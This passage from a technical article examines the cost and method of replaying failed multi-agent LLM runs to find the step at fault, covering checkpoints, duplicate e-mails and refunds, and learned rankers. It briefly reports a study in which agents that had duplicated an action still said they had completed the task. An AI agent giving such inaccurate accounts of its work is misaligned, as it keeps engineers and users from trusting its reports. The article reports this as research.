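| Shapley values, 20 orders, five re-runs per set | 127,500 | $22,950 |

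The first row assumes that Claude Fable 5.2 itself reads the trace. A tracer with eight billion parameters should cost much less.

Most of the cost comes from reading input. Input also makes up most of the tokens in methods that never re-run anything, and *CoLFA* (2026) reports that input accounted for more than 86% of the tokens for every attribution method it compared. Re-runs share a prefix, so caching it can reduce the cost of reading. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists $0.20 per million tokens for reading cached text and at least $10 per million for storing new text in the cache. If 90% of each request came from the cache, a step would cost about 4.4 cents, and the 12,750 steps about $556.

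Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the replays would also lower the cost, to a quarter of the uncached price. But an engineer should replay a failure with the model that produced it, because Liao and Liang found that the best step to repair often changes with the model.

### What two research groups ran

Ma and colleagues tested 234 suspicions on Magentic-One with three re-runs each. That made 702 re-runs across 73 failed tasks, or almost ten per task. DoVer validated 49 of the suspicions, which is about 14 re-runs for each one validated, and a matching set of placebos would have doubled that. At 25.5 steps per re-run and 18 cents per step, 702 re-runs would cost about $3,200. The tests are independent, so an engineer can run them at the same time.

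Bonagiri and colleagues report bills of about $85 for running CausalFlow on the four benchmarks and $45 for additional tests. They put the cost of a successful repair at 5 to 15 cents. Dividing each bill by the number of repairs gives a wider range, from 5 cents on MBPP to 51 cents on SealQA Hard, but the bills also cover producing the original runs. Even 51 cents is cheap for replay, partly because the runs were short and CausalFlow did not continue most of them.

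A comparison in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which introduced the CHIEF method, gives the number of tokens per failed run on Who&When:

| Method | Hand-crafted | Algorithm-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the entire log at once | 21,581 | 5,833 |
| Judge reading step by step | 87,720 | 6,533 |
| CHIEF | 55,085 | 19,504 |
| FAMAS, which re-runs the failed task repeatedly | 431,620 | 116,660 |

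Both numbers for FAMAS are exactly 20 times those in the first row, so they are probably estimates that assume 20 re-runs, each using as many tokens as one reading of the log. If so, they are probably too low, because agents reread the growing history at every step of a run.

### Checkpoints and resettable tools

Before the first re-run, an engineer also has to make it possible to restore the team to an earlier turn. For the mathematics team MathChat, Ma and colleagues wrote about a thousand lines of code to save the conversation, the agents' prompts and tools, and the model settings after every turn. One engineer wrote the code in a few days with an AI coding assistant.

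MathChat was easy to replay because it has no lasting environment. For teams that do have one, *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and its environment together. General tools such as CRIU and DMTCP can save a running program, but the engineer has to handle the agent's side of the recovery.

Some agent frameworks already include checkpoints. LangGraph, for instance, resumes from a saved point without re-running the earlier steps. But LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that LangGraph treats a subgraph, a nested group of steps, as one step by default. If the web searcher were a subgraph, an engineer could restart all thirty of its turns but could not return to the twentieth unless the developer had first given the subgraph its own checkpoints.

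Checkpoints also take time to create. *RippleCP* (2026) measures whether a checkpoint in a coding run saves time overall by timing recoveries from the same later failure and accounting for the time spent on the checkpoint. The measurements are meant to train a model that predicts where checkpoints will save time. Checkpoints should save time more easily in failure attribution, since ten re-runs from the same point need only one checkpoint.

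### Sent e-mails and repeated charges

Suppose the agents e-mailed a customer at step 40 of the failed run. Any re-run that starts at or before that step may send the e-mail again, so ten re-runs from each of the 40 steps could send 400 e-mails.

Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo actions outside the system, such as sending an e-mail. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect only once. Users had reported, for example, that a CrewAI team sent its e-mails twice. LangChain warns that LangGraph repeats requests to outside services when it replays the steps after a checkpoint.

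Online services often guard against duplicate requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a request it has already carried out. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services where a request could appear to fail after it had taken effect. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so engineers can't rely on the agent's report to detect duplicates.

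These keys are designed for retries, which repeat the same action, but replay often changes the action on purpose. If a correction lowers a refund from £50 to £20 and the replay reuses the old key, a service like the billing system in Li's tests will reject the request. With a new key, the customer receives both refunds.

Recorded results solve this only for the steps before the correction. After it, the agents may write an e-mail that they never sent in the original run, and no recorded reply exists for it. So the engineer needs a private copy or a simulation of each service that can change something. If the agents use many services, building these may well cost more than the model calls.

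### Predicting which steps are worth re-running

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict what replay would find before anyone pays for it. Their system works on events, which are smaller than steps:

1. A program turns the trace into a graph. Each message, tool call, decision, memory entry and handover between agents becomes a node, and links show which events passed work or information to which others.
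2. The program adds details to each node, such as its position in the chain of handovers, whether later events use what it stored, and signs of uncertainty. If the model's internal activity is available, the program can add that too.
3. It calculates 13 features of each event. One is centrality, which measures how well connected the event is. Others measure how new its content is and how much the agents disagree.
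4. A ranker made of 400 small decision trees orders the events by the effect that replay would probably measure.
5. The engineer spends the available re-runs on the events at the top of the list.

In the bicycle-theft run, the web searcher's message at step 2 would probably rank high, because everything the coder did depended on the file.

To train the ranker, Cha and colleagues removed events from recorded runs one at a time and replayed the rest. They measured each event's effect by combining the change in the outcome with changes in the state and course of the run. Training still requires replay, but the trained ranker runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor and makes no calls to a language model.

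They tested the approach on 163,815 events in 37 groups of traces. Most of the traces are adaptations of question-answering, mathematics, summarisation and programming datasets, and six groups come from a small model working live. The measure is the share of the five most influential events that a method places among its own top five:

| Method | Replay calls per trace | Share found |
|---|---|---|
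| Last five events | 0 | 29% |
| Five random events | 0 | 45% |
| Five most central events | 0 | 65% |
| Simple weighted sum of the features | 0 | 73% |
| Active replay | 11.8 | 91% |

The weighted sum thus saves about 12 replay calls per trace and loses 18 percentage points. The ranker scored much higher, at 93% on groups of traces it had not seen in training, but this was in a separate evaluation, where the most central events also did better than in the first (74%). The ranker's score is above the first evaluation's "upper bound" of 89%, so the two sets of results are probably not fully comparable, and the 93% doesn't establish that the ranker avoids the loss. Cha and colleagues say that active replay is more accurate when an engineer has the resources for it.

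The traces also seem to have been short. Five random events would include 45% of the top five if there were about 11 to choose from, but only 10% if there were 50, so the ranker could be much less accurate on long runs.

A greater limitation is that the replays remove events rather than correct them. Removing the orchestrator's harmless request at step 1 would leave the bicycle team with nothing to do, so the request would count as highly influential. The ranker finds influential events, but an engineer still has to test which of them were mistakes. The replays were also deterministic, so the training labels don't account for chance.

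Within those limits, the ranker could save a lot of computation. Testing only its top five steps in a 50-step failure, with five corrections and five placebos each, takes about 1,275 step executions, a tenth of the 12,750 needed to test every step. If the step that caused the failure is not among those five, re-running them more times will not find it.

Cha and colleagues also trained a similar ranker on Who&When, using simple features such as a step's position and length. It found the labelled step in 36.5% of the algorithm-generated runs and 24.1% of the hand-crafted ones, about as often as AgenTracer-8B, though it had the advantage of training on other runs from the same benchmark. Always picking the longest step found the labelled step in 11 of the hand-crafted runs (19.0%), one fewer than AgenTracer-8B.

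### Watching only the next three steps

Stopping each re-run early also saves computation. Chen and colleagues did this in the replay experiment on their benchmark, TraceElephant. A language-model agent searched the trace and named up to three suspected steps, giving a reason for each and describing what the step should have produced. The researchers then replayed the run up to the suspected step and changed the input to the agent acting there, to steer it away from the mistake. They let the multi-agent system continue for only three more steps, then checked whether those steps matched the description and whether the original problem came back.

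With three suspects, this takes about 12 new step executions, compared with about 77 for full continuations in a 50-step run. The gain in accuracy was small. The method found the labelled step in six more of the 220 runs when it had the correct answer to the task, and in three more when it did not.

Chen and colleagues stopped early for reasons other than cost. They found that many teams had deeper design problems, so a run could still fail after a good correction, and that observing more than three steps added random variation, while observing fewer often showed no change in behaviour. A short replay can therefore suggest that a correction improved the team's next actions, but it can't show that it would have saved the run.

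A three-step replay misses any effect that takes more than three steps to appear. In the bicycle run, three steps are enough, because the coder's script would find the 2024 records two steps after the corrected download. In the infant-formula case, the wrong file arrived at step 2 and the evidence appeared at step 11. A replay from step 2 would end at step 5, so it might show the web agent fetching a different file, but not whether the file changed the answer. A short replay can also wrongly count a new plan as a fix if the plan looks sensible for three steps and fails at the tenth.

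Delayed effects are probably common in the runs where replay would be most useful. On Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues identified only 8% of the labelled steps in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those in the last third. They suggest that early planning mistakes often stay hidden until later work fails. A possible compromise is to use short replays for late suspects and replays to the end of the run for early ones.

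### When training a tracer pays

A tracer needs no replay for each new failure, but someone has to pay for its training labels first. If the labels cost L, the training costs G, and the tracer saves s dollars on each failure, training pays after

n = (L + G) / s failures

Suppose a company wants 2,000 labelled runs of 50 steps each, at 18 cents per step. An inserted error at a random step needs one continuation of 25.5 steps on average, or $4.59, if the team fails on the first try. Scanning a natural failure with a culprit at step 25 takes 950 step executions, or $171. The labels would therefore cost $9,180 if all of them came from inserted errors and $175,590 if half came from scans. The table shows how many failures the company would need to diagnose before the tracer paid for itself, leaving out G and the small cost of running the tracer:

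| What the tracer replaces | Saving per failure | Inserted errors only | Half from scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten re-runs at every step | $2,295 | 4 | 77 |
| Three suspects, three re-runs and three placebos each | $83 | 110 | 2,100 |
| Three suspects, three re-runs each | $41 | 220 | 4,300 |
| One pass of a prompted judge | $0.28 | 33,000 | 627,000 |

Real labels may take more or less computation than this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained labels for only 53% of the runs they collected for AgenTracer, and a scan that finds no culprit still uses all 1,275 step executions. Shorter runs need far fewer, because the number of step executions grows with the square of the run's length. Labels from inserted errors take the least computation but carry the greatest risk, because a tracer trained only on such errors may learn to recognise the insertion.

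The first three rows make the tracer look better than it is because they treat its answer as a substitute for a tested one. AgenTracer-8B found the labelled step in only about a fifth of the hand-crafted Who&When runs. Ma and colleagues suggest a more realistic use, with a tracer picking the candidates that DoVer then tests. A prompted judge can also pick them for about 28 cents, and several such judges are now more accurate than AgenTracer-8B.

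To justify its cost in that role, a tracer would have to choose suspects better than the judge does. If it let the engineer test one fewer suspect per failure, it would save three re-runs, or about $14, each time. Training would then pay for itself after about 670 failures with the cheaper labels and 12,800 with the mixed set. Those failures would have to occur before the company's team changed so much that the tracer needed new labels.
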